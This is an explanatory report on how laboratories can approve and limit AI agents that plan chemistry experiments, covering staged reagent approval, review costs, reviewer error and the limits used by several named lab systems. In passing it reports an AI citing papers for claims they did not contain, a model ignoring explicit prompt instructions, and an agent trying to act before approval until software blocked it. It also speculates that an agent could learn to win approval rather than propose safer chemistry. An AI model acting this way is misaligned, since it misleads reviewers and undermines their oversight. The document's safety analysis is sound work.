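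An agent can draft most of this in minutes. The reviewer still has to open the papers the agent cites, because the AI system in the nitrogen campaign attributed claims to papers that didn't contain them.

Two people should sign off. The chemist running the campaign understands the reaction best but also wants the result, so the second signature should come from someone outside the project, such as the laboratory's safety officer. Each signer can authorize a different amount of work.

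| Grant | What it permits | When it makes sense | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | A single plate or flask, exactly as written | First use of a substance | After the run |
| One reagent within set conditions | Any experiment in the table that keeps to the agreed amounts and temperatures | The reagent has behaved well in wells | On a fixed date, or when the table changes |
| A class | Any member of a defined family of reagents, or any reaction of one type | The laboratory has data on several members, including the least stable | On a fixed date, or when one member behaves unexpectedly |

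A change of supplier, base or maximum temperature should also end a grant early. So should a new reagent, because a reviewer who checked a solvent against 35 substances hasn't considered the thirty-sixth. The laboratory should withdraw a grant at once if an alarm sounds, an instrument finds a large unexplained product, or chemists publish a new warning. For example, a laboratory that had approved DIC with Oxyma would have had to reopen that approval in 2019.

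The robot's software has to check every experiment against the grant. In the Toronto campaign, the researcher got past an approved limit by editing a database record, so only the people who signed a grant should be able to change it.

### One solvent, four stages

Suppose the agent working on the Suzuki table asks for a seventh solvent, ethyl lactate, expecting it to dissolve some starting materials better than the six on the list. Food makers also use ethyl lactate as a flavouring, and its hazards are mild. The hottest temperature in the table is 100 °C.

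| Stage | What people do | Pass condition | What passing permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Check the solvent against everything in the vessel and the waste | No unresolved hazard, and no chemical group that makes molecules explosive | Buying one small bottle and testing milligrams |
| Small-sample test | Heat a few milligrams of the whole mixture in a calorimeter | Below 200 °C, no heat beyond what the approved solvents show or the review predicted | One plate |
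| Microlitre wells | Run 96 reactions of 100 microlitres | No leaking seals, no alarms and no large unidentified product | Any of the 4,000 new experiments, in wells, for a year |
| Bench scale | Repeat the best reaction at 1 millilitre, then at 10 | Temperature within 5 °C of the prediction, no unexpected gas, and the same product as in the well | This reaction at up to 10 millilitres |

The paper review finds that ethyl lactate is flammable and its vapour can ignite at around 50 °C, so the wells must stay sealed while they are hot and the enclosure must have no source of sparks. The review also finds that ethyl lactate is an ester, a type of compound that bases slowly split, which here would produce ethanol and a salt of lactic acid. Both products are mild, and the base is too dilute to warm the mixture by more than a few degrees, but the reaction could use up base that the coupling needs.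 The reviewer approves the solvent on condition that the robot keeps the base in a separate stock and adds it last.

In the second stage, a technician scans the mixture with each of the eight catalysts, because a catalyst can speed up decomposition. She also scans the same eight mixtures in an approved solvent for comparison. Sixteen scans of 75 minutes each take 20 hours. Many chemists would skip these scans for such a mild solvent, and a sensible procedure would let a reviewer waive them with a written reason.

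The plate compares 48 pairs of starting materials in ethyl lactate and in the best approved solvent. It uses less than 5 millilitres of ethyl lactate, and the leftovers go into their own waste bottle, which someone checks the next day. Yield isn't part of the pass condition, so a solvent that gives poor yields can still pass.

At the bench, the chemist needs a second kind of analysis to confirm the product, since two compounds can have the same mass. Scaling up straight from a well to 1 millilitre is reasonable only because the Suzuki coupling is familiar. An unfamiliar reaction would need to be scaled up in the threefold steps that the University of Illinois recommends.

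### The prior-approval rule

*Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (29 CFR 1910.1450), a standard from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, already requires employers to have a written Chemical Hygiene Plan. The plan must state when an operation, procedure or activity needs approval from the employer, or someone the employer designates, before work begins. Lab Manager, a trade publication, gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example, but the employer chooses which work needs approval.

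A laboratory could therefore add staged expansion to its existing plan with one sentence saying that an agent may not use a reagent or reaction class outside the approved list until a named person has signed. The standard also provides for a Chemical Hygiene Officer, an employee qualified by training or experience to give technical guidance, who would be an obvious second signer. If a reaction makes a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume it is hazardous, which is a useful default for chemistry an agent has chosen.

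The standard is less helpful on fires and explosions. OSHA defines a hazardous chemical as one that threatens health or can displace the air in a room. It defines explosive, flammable and self-reactive substances separately, as physical hazards. A laboratory that copied this wording into its approval rule could require a signature for a mildly toxic solvent but not for an unstable solid. The CSB made a similar criticism after the Texas Tech explosion.

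The standard covers only work with containers that one person can handle easily and safely, and it excludes production. A company that sells the compounds its robots make would need to check whether its platform still counts as a laboratory. OSHA's detailed recommendations aren't mandatory. They draw on the National Research Council's safety guide and appear as an appendix in the Federal Register (2013).

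### Software that prompts people to reconsider

An "AI advisor" from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago shows how software could prompt people to consider a change. Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*. They modelled it on software for investors and added it to Polybot, an autonomous laboratory that coats surfaces with a conducting polymer, turns the films into transistors and measures how well they work.

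The search space had 20 coating speeds, 12 temperatures, 6 polymer concentrations and 3 groove widths in the underlying surface, or 4,320 combinations. After 21 initial experiments, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser improved the results for 12 trials and then stalled. The advisor, which had been retraining several prediction models after each result, detected the decline and recommended a different model. It also provided an analysis of which settings mattered most. The researchers changed the model and refined the ranges of the settings.

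About 20 trials later, Polybot reached its best result, roughly 30% above the optimiser's earlier best and 2.5 times the value for films made by the usual method. The whole campaign took 64 trials. Dai and colleagues also continued the search with the old model, and its results kept falling. But both models were then searching the refined space, so the comparison shows the benefit of changing the model, not how much changing the space helped.

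The team varied only how it processed one polymer, so the campaign brought no new substances into the laboratory. The advisor monitored for poor progress, not danger. In UChicago News' *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*, Jie Xu, who led the team, describes the advisor as a prompt that leaves the decision to the researchers.

The same kind of prompt could start a request for a new reagent, but it shouldn't count as evidence for approving the reagent. It arrives when a campaign is going badly and the researchers most want a change, which is a poor time to judge a hazard.

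### What review costs

In practice, people have to approve plans, reagents or classes, because approving experiments one at a time takes too long. A reviewer might need a few hours for the ethyl lactate request, which would open 4,000 experiments. Reviewing 5,000 reactions individually, at two minutes each, would take about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work. The first cycle of the Chan–Lam campaign was about that size. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* puts the laboratory's capacity at 12,000 experiments a week, which would require 400 hours of review a week, or ten full-time reviewers.

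Spending two minutes on each reaction would also mean repeating much of the work. Suppose the 5,000 reactions use only 50 substances. A reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each substance and 10 minutes on each of, say, 60 pairs that a compatibility chart flags. This would take about 27 hours, a sixth of the time, and the review would be better because nobody can research an unfamiliar pair in two minutes.

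A person could correctly approve all 5,000 reactions and still miss hazards that don't appear in any single one, such as the concentrated stock solutions, the gas from a whole plate or the mixture in the waste bottle.

Someone who approves a whole plan may see a list of ingredients and temperatures but not the order in which the robot adds the ingredients. Approving a class of reagents assumes that its members behave alike, which would have been wrong for DIC and its close relative TBEC.

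Faster research makes the problem worse. Maria planned the first 384 experiments of the nitrogen campaign in 30 minutes, and UA.News reports that such systems could run thousands of research cycles in parallel. Even if each review took only half a day, 1,000 cycles would need 500 working days of review. A laboratory working at that speed would have to hire many reviewers or grant much broader permissions.

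### Is an expansion worth the trouble?

A laboratory can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to pay. It should approve a request only if

p × V > C + r × L.

Here p is the chance that the expansion leads to something useful, and V is the value of that result. C is the cost of review and testing, r is the chance of an accident despite all the precautions, and L is the cost of that accident.

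Take three invented cases, with a useful result worth $100,000 each time:

| Request | p × V | C | r × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl lactate | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 | $2,000 | 1 in 100,000 × $5 million = $50 | Approve |
| A reactive reagent, up to bench scale | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 | $6,000 | 1 in 1,000 × $5 million = $5,000 | Refuse |
| The same reagent, in wells only | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 | $6,000 | 1 in 1,000 × $500,000 = $500 | Approve |

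The reactive reagent is twice as likely to be useful as ethyl lactate, but the laboratory should still refuse it at bench scale. The reagent passes in wells because an accident there would do less damage. The example generously assumes that a result in wells is worth as much as one at the bench, but a lower value would often still justify a first plate.

The hardest number to estimate is r, so reviewers can instead calculate the highest r at which the request would still pass. For the reactive reagent at bench scale, that is ($10,000 − $6,000) / $5 million, or 1 in 1,250. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the risk is clearly lower than that. For unfamiliar chemistry, often nobody will know, since ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 accident-free campaigns.

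The estimate of p can also be badly wrong. GPT-5.4's notes described TEMPO as an uncertain probe, so a strict version of this rule might have excluded it before the first plate was run. This is a good reason to keep the early stages small.

Money is also a poor measure of some of the losses. The company gets most of the benefit of a discovery, while the technician who refills the machine bears much of the risk. A laboratory should therefore set fixed limits on quantity and toxicity first, and use the rule only to choose among requests within those limits.

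### How often do reviewers miss things?

Staged expansion depends on reviewers who can recognise a bad request, but there is little direct evidence of how well chemists do this. The closest measurement is from LABSHIELD, where trained people underestimated the risk in 5.5% of the more dangerous scenes. However, spotting known hazards like those is easier than judging an untried mixture.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, suggests that the agent's paperwork could make reviewers less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated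 about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

The effect may be smaller for a chemist reviewing a reagent, who has more time than a radiologist reading an image and can look things up. But an agent's request comes with a fluent hazard assessment and a list of references, which may be more persuasive than a single number.

Another problem is that real hazards are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for target objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If hazard review worked the same way, a reviewer of 1,000 requests, 10 of them hazardous, would miss 3. Nobody seems to have tested this with chemical plans, which people read rather than search visually.

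The best evidence on human review from automated chemistry concerns mistakes in instructions. R&D World describes tests of AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which AI agents turn a scientist's goal into commands for a laboratory robot. Results improved significantly when an expert engineer worked with the system, but the expert still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's questions got less accurate results than the system did alone.

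The tests used five benchmark experiments on one type of machine and didn't measure hazards. But a missing stirring command can also be a safety problem, because a reagent that settles in one place may react all at once when disturbed. The non-experts' results suggest that approval from someone who doesn't know the work may be worthless or even harmful, so it matters that sign-off rules require a competent reviewer.

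AutoLabs also checks its own instructions before they reach the robot. Checks that followed a list of points, such as units, timing and transfers between plates, made the procedures more correct. Checks without a list were better at finding wrong amounts but sometimes added unnecessary steps. Running both kinds before a person sees the plan would let the reviewer spend more time on the chemistry.

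### One catch and one miss

Reviewers in Molecule.one's two campaigns recognized that DMSO was a problem in the Chan–Lam experiments and removed it, but they missed the incompatible pair in the nitrogen campaign and approved it.

The catch shows that chemists can notice a problem between two ingredients that aren't the focus of the proposal, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the reaction would have been dangerous. People and an AI system can also overlook the same pair, as the miss shows, but reviewers may look harder for dangerous pairs than for unproductive ones.

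Two cases are also too few to estimate a detection rate. If reviewers caught one problem out of two, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. That range assumes the two cases are a fair sample, which they probably aren't. Chemists found the incompatible pair because it ruined nearly 384 experiments. Reviewers could also have missed a hazard that caused no trouble, and nobody would have recorded it.

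According to the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026), the researchers in the nitrogen campaign think more computing power could fix some of the system's faults, though the methods also need refinement. More computing power might well have helped the system find this incompatibility, but it would help less with a hazard missing from the literature.

### Does sign-off become a formality?

Sceptics can accept every stage of this procedure and still expect the reviews to become less careful over time. After a hundred harmless requests, the reviewer starts to skim, especially when colleagues are waiting for the plate, the agent has answered every question on the form, and the other person has already signed. If 99 of every 100 requests are safe, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time, and the laboratory's records will look much the same as if the reviews had been careful.

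Henry Chan, one of the researchers behind the AI advisor, told UChicago News that the team wants future versions to learn from people's decisions. That makes sense for choosing experiments, but an agent that learned from sign-off decisions in the same way might get better at getting requests approved without proposing safer chemistry.

A second, independent reviewer can catch hazards that the first one misses. If two people each catch 80% of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If the second person relies on the first signature, together they could still miss nearly 20%. Reviewers therefore have to work separately, and each should list the hazards they expect before reading the agent's assessment, so that its wording influences them less. Even then, two chemists with the same training will miss some of the same hazards.

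Another is to sample past approvals. Suppose a laboratory grants 200 requests a year and an outside chemist re-examines 20 of them. If 5% of the approvals were mistakes, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one. If 1% were mistakes, the chance falls to about 18%. Sampling can therefore expose a careless reviewer but will usually miss a good reviewer's rare error.

Planted test cases are the most direct way to measure how reliably reviewers catch hazards. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether the screeners notice. A laboratory could do the same with invented requests, such as one that puts a solvent next to an oxidant it is known to react with. The software must block these requests from reaching the robot, so that a missed test can't cause an accident. Reviewers would also see hazardous requests more often, which may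 help them stay attentive.

A reviewer who caught 18 of 20 planted hazards would have a measured detection rate of 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The laboratory would at least know whether its reviewers were reading the requests, and it could bar any who failed from signing until they had retrained.

Planted cases can include only known hazards. In 2015, nobody could have planted the reaction between DIC and Oxyma, and a reviewer who caught every planted case would probably have approved it. For unknown hazards, a laboratory has to rely on protections that don't depend on the reviewer being right, such as small quantities, good ventilation and sensors that can detect unexpected gases.

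## Where have laboratory operators drawn the line?

Most of the laboratories compared here choose the reagents and reactions before the software starts. A reviewer who judges a steady stream of unfamiliar requests will eventually miss a hazard, and choosing in advance avoids much of that problem.

Coscientist is the oldest system in the table. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University later gave that name to the agent that Boiko and colleagues tested on Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings in 2023. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes robots at the University of Liverpool that carry samples between a synthesis machine and instruments that people also use. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) system whose errors an expert reviewer sometimes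 missed. PoLARIS makes light-emitting crystals in tiny droplets, according to the North Carolina State University press release *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*. The table also includes the Toronto agent and Molecule.one.

| System | Who chooses the reaction class | Who chooses the reagents | What the software may add | Approval before a run | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
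| Coscientist, 2023 | People | The agent, from a plate that people stocked | Nothing | The software sends its finished protocol to the robot | Wells on a plate |
| Liverpool robots, 2024 | People | People | Larger repeats of reactions that pass its tests | People set the pass criteria in advance | Screening reactions, then larger ones |
| AutoLabs, 2026 | People | People | Settings that the user leaves out | A person reviews the procedure | Vials of 0.5 to 10 millilitres |
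| PoLARIS, 2026 | People | People | New amounts, temperatures and times | People set the goal and ingredients in advance | Droplets |
| Toronto agent, 2026 | People | The agent, from stock, with chemists reviewing | The order of measurements, and repeats | A researcher approves the campaign once | Wells of 0.2 millilitres |
| Molecule.one, 2026 | People for the Chan–Lam campaign, AI for the nitrogen campaign | AI, with chemists reviewing | Reagents on no prior list | Chemists review and change the plan | Mostly 10 to 100 microlitres, then flasks |

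People chose the reaction class in every case except Molecule.one's nitrogen campaign. The choice of reagents varies more, since an agent that "chooses its reagents" may be picking from one plate, from a laboratory's shelves, or from everything that suppliers sell. Even within one project, it can be unclear who chose the reagents. Liu and colleagues write both that the Toronto agent proposed the list of oxidants and that humans designed the plate.

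The amount of work covered by one approval also varies. A person reviews each AutoLabs procedure, while the Toronto researcher approved a whole campaign at once. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. Approving each one would have kept a chemist at a screen all day, reviewing reactions that differed only in their settings.

### The plate as a boundary

A laboratory's stock can limit an agent that has no other limits on its chemistry, as it did with Coscientist. Boiko and colleagues stocked its plate with only two catalysts and two bases. If the plate also held five aryl halides, the agent could have assembled 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 Suzuki recipes, not counting changes to the amounts or the heating.

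Its planning was not limited in this way. The first step of its ibuprofen route used aluminium chloride, a catalyst that reacts violently with water. The plate held no aluminium chloride, so the plan was not carried out.

To run an experiment, the agent could send code to the laboratory's own robot, send instructions to a remote laboratory, or write a procedure for a person to follow. The plate limits only the robot. A chemist following a written procedure can take any bottle off the shelf, so the agent's search space is closed when it uses the robot but nearly open when it writes for a person.

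Boiko and colleagues also ran the agent's calculations inside an isolated software container to keep faulty code from damaging the host computer. The container couldn't stop the robot from mixing substances that are dangerous to combine, so chemical safety in the test depended largely on what people had put on the plate.

*ChemCrow* (2023) describes a language-model agent with 18 tools, including a connection to a remote robotic synthesis platform, so it could plan a synthesis and have a robot carry it out. Its developers tested it on 14 tasks, some of which were safety checks. Its checks for controlled chemicals and explosive hazards apply to the chemistry itself, so they would still work if somebody restocked the robot. However, they cover only the kinds of hazard described in their lists and rules.

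### Cloud laboratories

Cloud laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Boiko and colleagues gave their agent the documentation for one of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, which has its own programming language. In the three examples they present, the agent picked the right function for the user's request.

One argument for fully monitored cloud laboratories is that they are safer than machines anyone can operate remotely, because the large companies that run them screen requests and monitor the work. The argument was made about deliberate misuse, but part of it also applies to accidents. In a cloud laboratory, somebody other than the agent's user can refuse a mixture. That person also has a strong reason to be careful, because the company's staff work next to the reaction while the customer gets the result.

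A list of approved functions alone is a weak limit on the chemistry an agent can do, because a function that heats a sample will heat an unstable mixture as well as water. An agent restricted to 50 functions may still have an enormous range of reactions to try if it can choose what goes into the vials. To limit that range, a cloud laboratory would also need a list of permitted substances and a rule about which of them may be combined.

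### What the instruments can read

Dai and colleagues at Liverpool chose the reactions and building blocks themselves and left the later decisions to software. The software followed a set of rules instead of using a trained model, because the chemists were concerned that AI confined by its training data might stay too close to established knowledge and miss new chemistry.

In one experiment, the robots combined each of three amines with an isocyanate or an isothiocyanate, for six possible products. The software compared each mixture's nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which depends on how a molecule's atoms are connected, with those of the ingredients to see whether anything had reacted. It also searched the mass spectrometer's data for the expected product. Five of the six reactions passed. The software then repeated those five on a larger scale, checked that the results matched,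 and used the products in two further kinds of reaction. The work took almost four days, and people stepped in only to restock chemicals and supplies.

The software scaled up reactions without asking anyone, a step that should need separate approval when the chemistry is unfamiliar. It is easier to defend here because chemists had already chosen every reaction the software could scale up. The ingredients could still be hazardous. Isocyanates, for example, belong to the same chemical family as the gas that escaped at Bhopal. Experts who know how to handle a hazardous reagent may reasonably include it on a closed list, even if the laboratory wouldn't let an agent add it by itself.

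In the other, more open experiment, the robots mixed three carbonyl compounds and three amines with copper or zinc ions, which makes at most 18 combinations. These ingredients can assemble themselves into many different structures, so the chemists didn't give the software a specific target. It selected any mixture whose NMR spectrum suggested a symmetrical structure and whose mass matched a plausible assembly. It had the robots repeat each of these reactions six times, and then tested whether the products could hold smaller molecules inside them. As in the Glasgow search with 18 chemicals, the chemists fixed the ingredients but not the products.

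Dai and colleagues present their method as suitable for any chemistry that mass spectrometry and NMR can characterise. They came close to that limit when one of their products reacted with itself to form an extra ring. The new molecule had the same mass as the intended one, so the mass spectrometer couldn't tell them apart. The software was using only the mass data at that stage because the spectra from the small NMR instrument were too crowded to interpret automatically. A person noticed the difference in the NMR data, and X-ray measurements confirmed it.

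The mistake was harmless and the chemists caught it. But in a laboratory where the agent could add reagents, the software would pass more products that nobody had predicted, and a safety review of the next step would start from the wrong molecule. A laboratory therefore has good reason to expand its analysis before its reagent list.

### Fixed ingredients, free settings

PoLARIS searches for nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick. Researchers choose the starting materials and the goal, and the software varies the amounts, temperature and reaction time. Each recipe is made as a droplet moving through a narrow channel, and instruments measure how brightly the product glows. NC State says that there are billions of possible recipes and that the 12-hour campaign found the best crystals of this type.

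Before the software started, people restricted the campaign to materials without lead or other heavy metals. This protects whoever makes, uses or throws away the product, and probably makes the laboratory work safer as well.

NC State doesn't say why it fixed the starting materials. One reason may be the machine's design, since a flow system draws its ingredients from a limited number of feeds that someone has to prepare and connect. The scientists also wanted to learn how the reaction works, and if the software had changed the ingredients between droplets, the effect of temperature or time would have been harder to trace.

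PoLARIS can also switch from searching for materials to continuously producing the best one. That changes the hazard even though the recipe stays the same. The heated channel still holds very little at any moment, but product and leftover ingredients collect in a container downstream, and the supply bottles must be larger. A laboratory with a limit on droplet size would need another limit on how much the system may produce before a person checks it.

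### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

AutoLabs doesn't choose any chemistry. The user writes out the experiment, and several language-model agents work out the quantities, the arrangement of the vials and the order of the steps for a robot called Big Kahuna. PNNL's team tested it on five experiments:

| Experiment | What it involves | Volume per vial | Heating | Run on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
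| Calibration samples | Naphthalene in methanol | 10 millilitres | None | Yes |
| Battery electrolytes | Three lithium salts in a carbonate solvent | 0.5 millilitres | 40 °C | Yes |
| Imine synthesis | Benzaldehyde, ammonia and eight other compounds | 1 millilitre | 60 °C overnight | No |
| Ester synthesis | Acids and alcohols with sulfuric acid | 2 millilitres | 80 °C | No |
| Timed ester synthesis | The same type of reaction, stopped at six times | 2 millilitres | 80 °C | No |

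The 2026 journal version of *AutoLabs* reports that the robot's software ran all five procedures in a simulation mode in which the arms don't move. The robot physically carried out two of them, which only prepare solutions, so the published test doesn't include a chemical reaction that AutoLabs planned and Big Kahuna ran. The paper's account of the hardware tests doesn't explain why they stopped at two. PNNL's own *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that AutoLabs successfully translated every description into steps, but this refers to writing the procedures, not running them.

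R&D World lists the guardrails in AutoLabs. The system checks its own procedures, calculates quantities with software tools, asks the user about ambiguous details, compares each procedure with the robot's limits, and keeps a log. A person also reviews the procedure before the robot runs it.

Several of these safeguards are weaker than they sound. The developers put the robot's limits, such as the permitted vial sizes and settings, in the prompt that instructs the language model. Panapitiya and colleagues found that the model could lose track of those instructions in long conversations, so they added a final check. A stronger model sometimes disregarded explicit instructions in both the prompt and the checks, though this only led to some unnecessary additions of water. The best-performing agents also rarely used the calculation tools.

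AutoLabs adds something of its own only when the model fills in settings that the user leaves out. The agents almost always included the step of cooling the plate to 25 °C after heating when the description mentioned it, but omitted it about half the time when the description didn't. With AutoLabs, it's safer to write that step down, even though a chemist might assume that anyone would let a plate cool before handling it.

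The seven checks on the system's list cover units, delays, plates, transfers, the number and format of additions, and whether the solvent suits the chemicals, but none is a hazard review. One of the electrolyte salts, lithium hexafluorophosphate, releases toxic hydrogen fluoride on contact with moisture. Scientists use Big Kahuna for battery research, so the staff presumably know this salt well, but the software's checks don't cover its hazard.

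The ester experiment shows how a procedural slip can become a hazard even when all the reagents are approved and familiar. AutoLabs assigned the caps to the wrong plate, and the expert working with it didn't notice. The recipe calls for heating about 36 millimoles of methanol, spread over nine vials, to 80 °C. If all of it escaped into an unventilated enclosure of one cubic metre, the air would contain about 860 parts per million of methanol. That is far too little to ignite but over four times the US workplace limit of 200. An ordinary fume hood would remove the vapour.

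AutoLabs may also remove an accidental safeguard. According to PNNL, scientists and engineers used to spend weeks discussing each experiment before Big Kahuna could run it, so two people with different knowledge read every step. If a scientist can now prepare a procedure alone, the final human review becomes more important.

The Toronto team put its limits in software outside the model. A researcher approves a campaign's limits, then separately switches on the agent's ability to act. Several programs, including one on the instrument's own computer, then check each request. The agent can propose any action but cannot control the equipment directly.

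These checks refused or deferred 12 requests out of 465 actions in the physical campaign. Once, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled it. The software blocked the request, and the agent posted it in the project's chat for the researcher to consider. Most of the others were duplicates or conflicts over the instrument. These checks have a clear advantage over a limit in a prompt because they don't rely on the agent remembering its instructions.

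Liu and colleagues point out that their checks cover operations but not chemical hazards. The software would have blocked an unapproved instrument method, but it could not tell whether a mixture was dangerous. They suggest adding a separate chemical safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits. They also have not tried the emergency stop during a physical campaign.

A limit can also change how an agent searches. In the replays of the stored data, the agent measured the more promising wells early when the limit was tight. When Liu and colleagues allowed it 28 measurements, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on the 21st measurement. They ran the larger allowance only once, so the difference may be due to chance. If it holds up, a modest limit can help discovery as well as safety.

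### Which of these limits are about safety?

Most of the boundaries here have an obvious practical cause, and the operators seldom describe them as protection against chemical accidents.

| Limit | What sets it | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Coscientist's reagents | The stock on the plate | Someone refills the plate |
| ChemCrow's blocked substances | A safety rule | Someone edits the list |
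| Liverpool's reaction types | Chemists' choice, and what the instruments can read | Another instrument, or a new project |
| PoLARIS's starting materials | Researchers' choice, and probably the machine's feeds | A new goal or a new feed |
| AutoLabs' vials and settings | The robot | A different robot |
| The Toronto agent's wells and methods | A written approval | A new approval, or an edit to the record |

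ChemCrow's list is the clearest safety limit. The Toronto approvals are also deliberate controls, but they protect the instrument and the experiment more than the people nearby. In the remaining cases, a practical constraint or a research goal would have led operators to draw the same boundary even if they had never considered hazards.

Other laboratories also restrict the materials they use. The A-Lab excluded materials that react with air because its robots work in open air, and Onepot AI removes highly reactive molecules from its list of building blocks. Both rules probably make accidents less likely, whether or not that was their purpose.

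People who favour open choice can fairly argue that these closed spaces don't show that experts consider open choice too dangerous, because using one plate of reagents doesn't mean a laboratory has rejected the others.

The reason for a boundary also affects what happens when it moves. If a chemist sets a temperature limit because a mixture decomposes above it, anyone who wants to raise the limit has to consider decomposition first. If the limit is only the highest setting on a heater, a laboratory that buys a better heater may raise it without noticing that the old limit was a safeguard. The same applies to reagent stock. Refilling Coscientist's plate with different bottles would expand its search space in a few minutes, with no change to the software.

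An operator could easily address this by recording the reason beside each limit. For example, a rule against reagents that react with water could note that the waste contains water. The next person would then know what to check. Without the reason, they might think the rule was an old preference that they could safely drop.

### When operators moved the line

The Liverpool group loosened the limits on its automated chemistry between projects. Its earlier mobile robot worked only on using light to produce hydrogen, and its one instrument gave a simple number for each experiment. That setup couldn't handle reactions in organic solvents. The group then added a commercial synthesis machine and two better instruments, which opened the system to general synthesis. Dai and colleagues explain the change in terms of handling and measurement, which fits the view that the equipment's capability had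 set the earlier limit.

Molecule.one also loosened its limits when it left the reaction class open in the nitrogen campaign. The first campaign's success may have encouraged this, but TEMPO's good results in a known reaction are little evidence about the hazards of an unknown one.

The Toronto researcher who bypassed the approved limit on measurements raised it from 20 to 30 about 20 minutes after approving the campaign. The campaign used exactly 20 measurements, so it never needed the higher limit. People will work around a limit that they can't change through the proper route, as this researcher did, so a laboratory that wants people to keep to its reagent list needs a quick way to request additions.

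AutoLabs is the clearest case of an operator tightening its controls. Its developers added the final check after they saw the model lose track of its instructions. Gihan Panapitiya, who led the work, told R&D World that they are building ways to add more guardrails over time.

The same team plans to extend the agent to literature review, hypothesis generation and continuous self-improvement. An agent that generates hypotheses could soon suggest reagents, but the current safeguards rely on a person having already chosen them. Before making that change, PNNL would need to add a hazard check and a reviewer who looks at the chemistry as well as the procedure.
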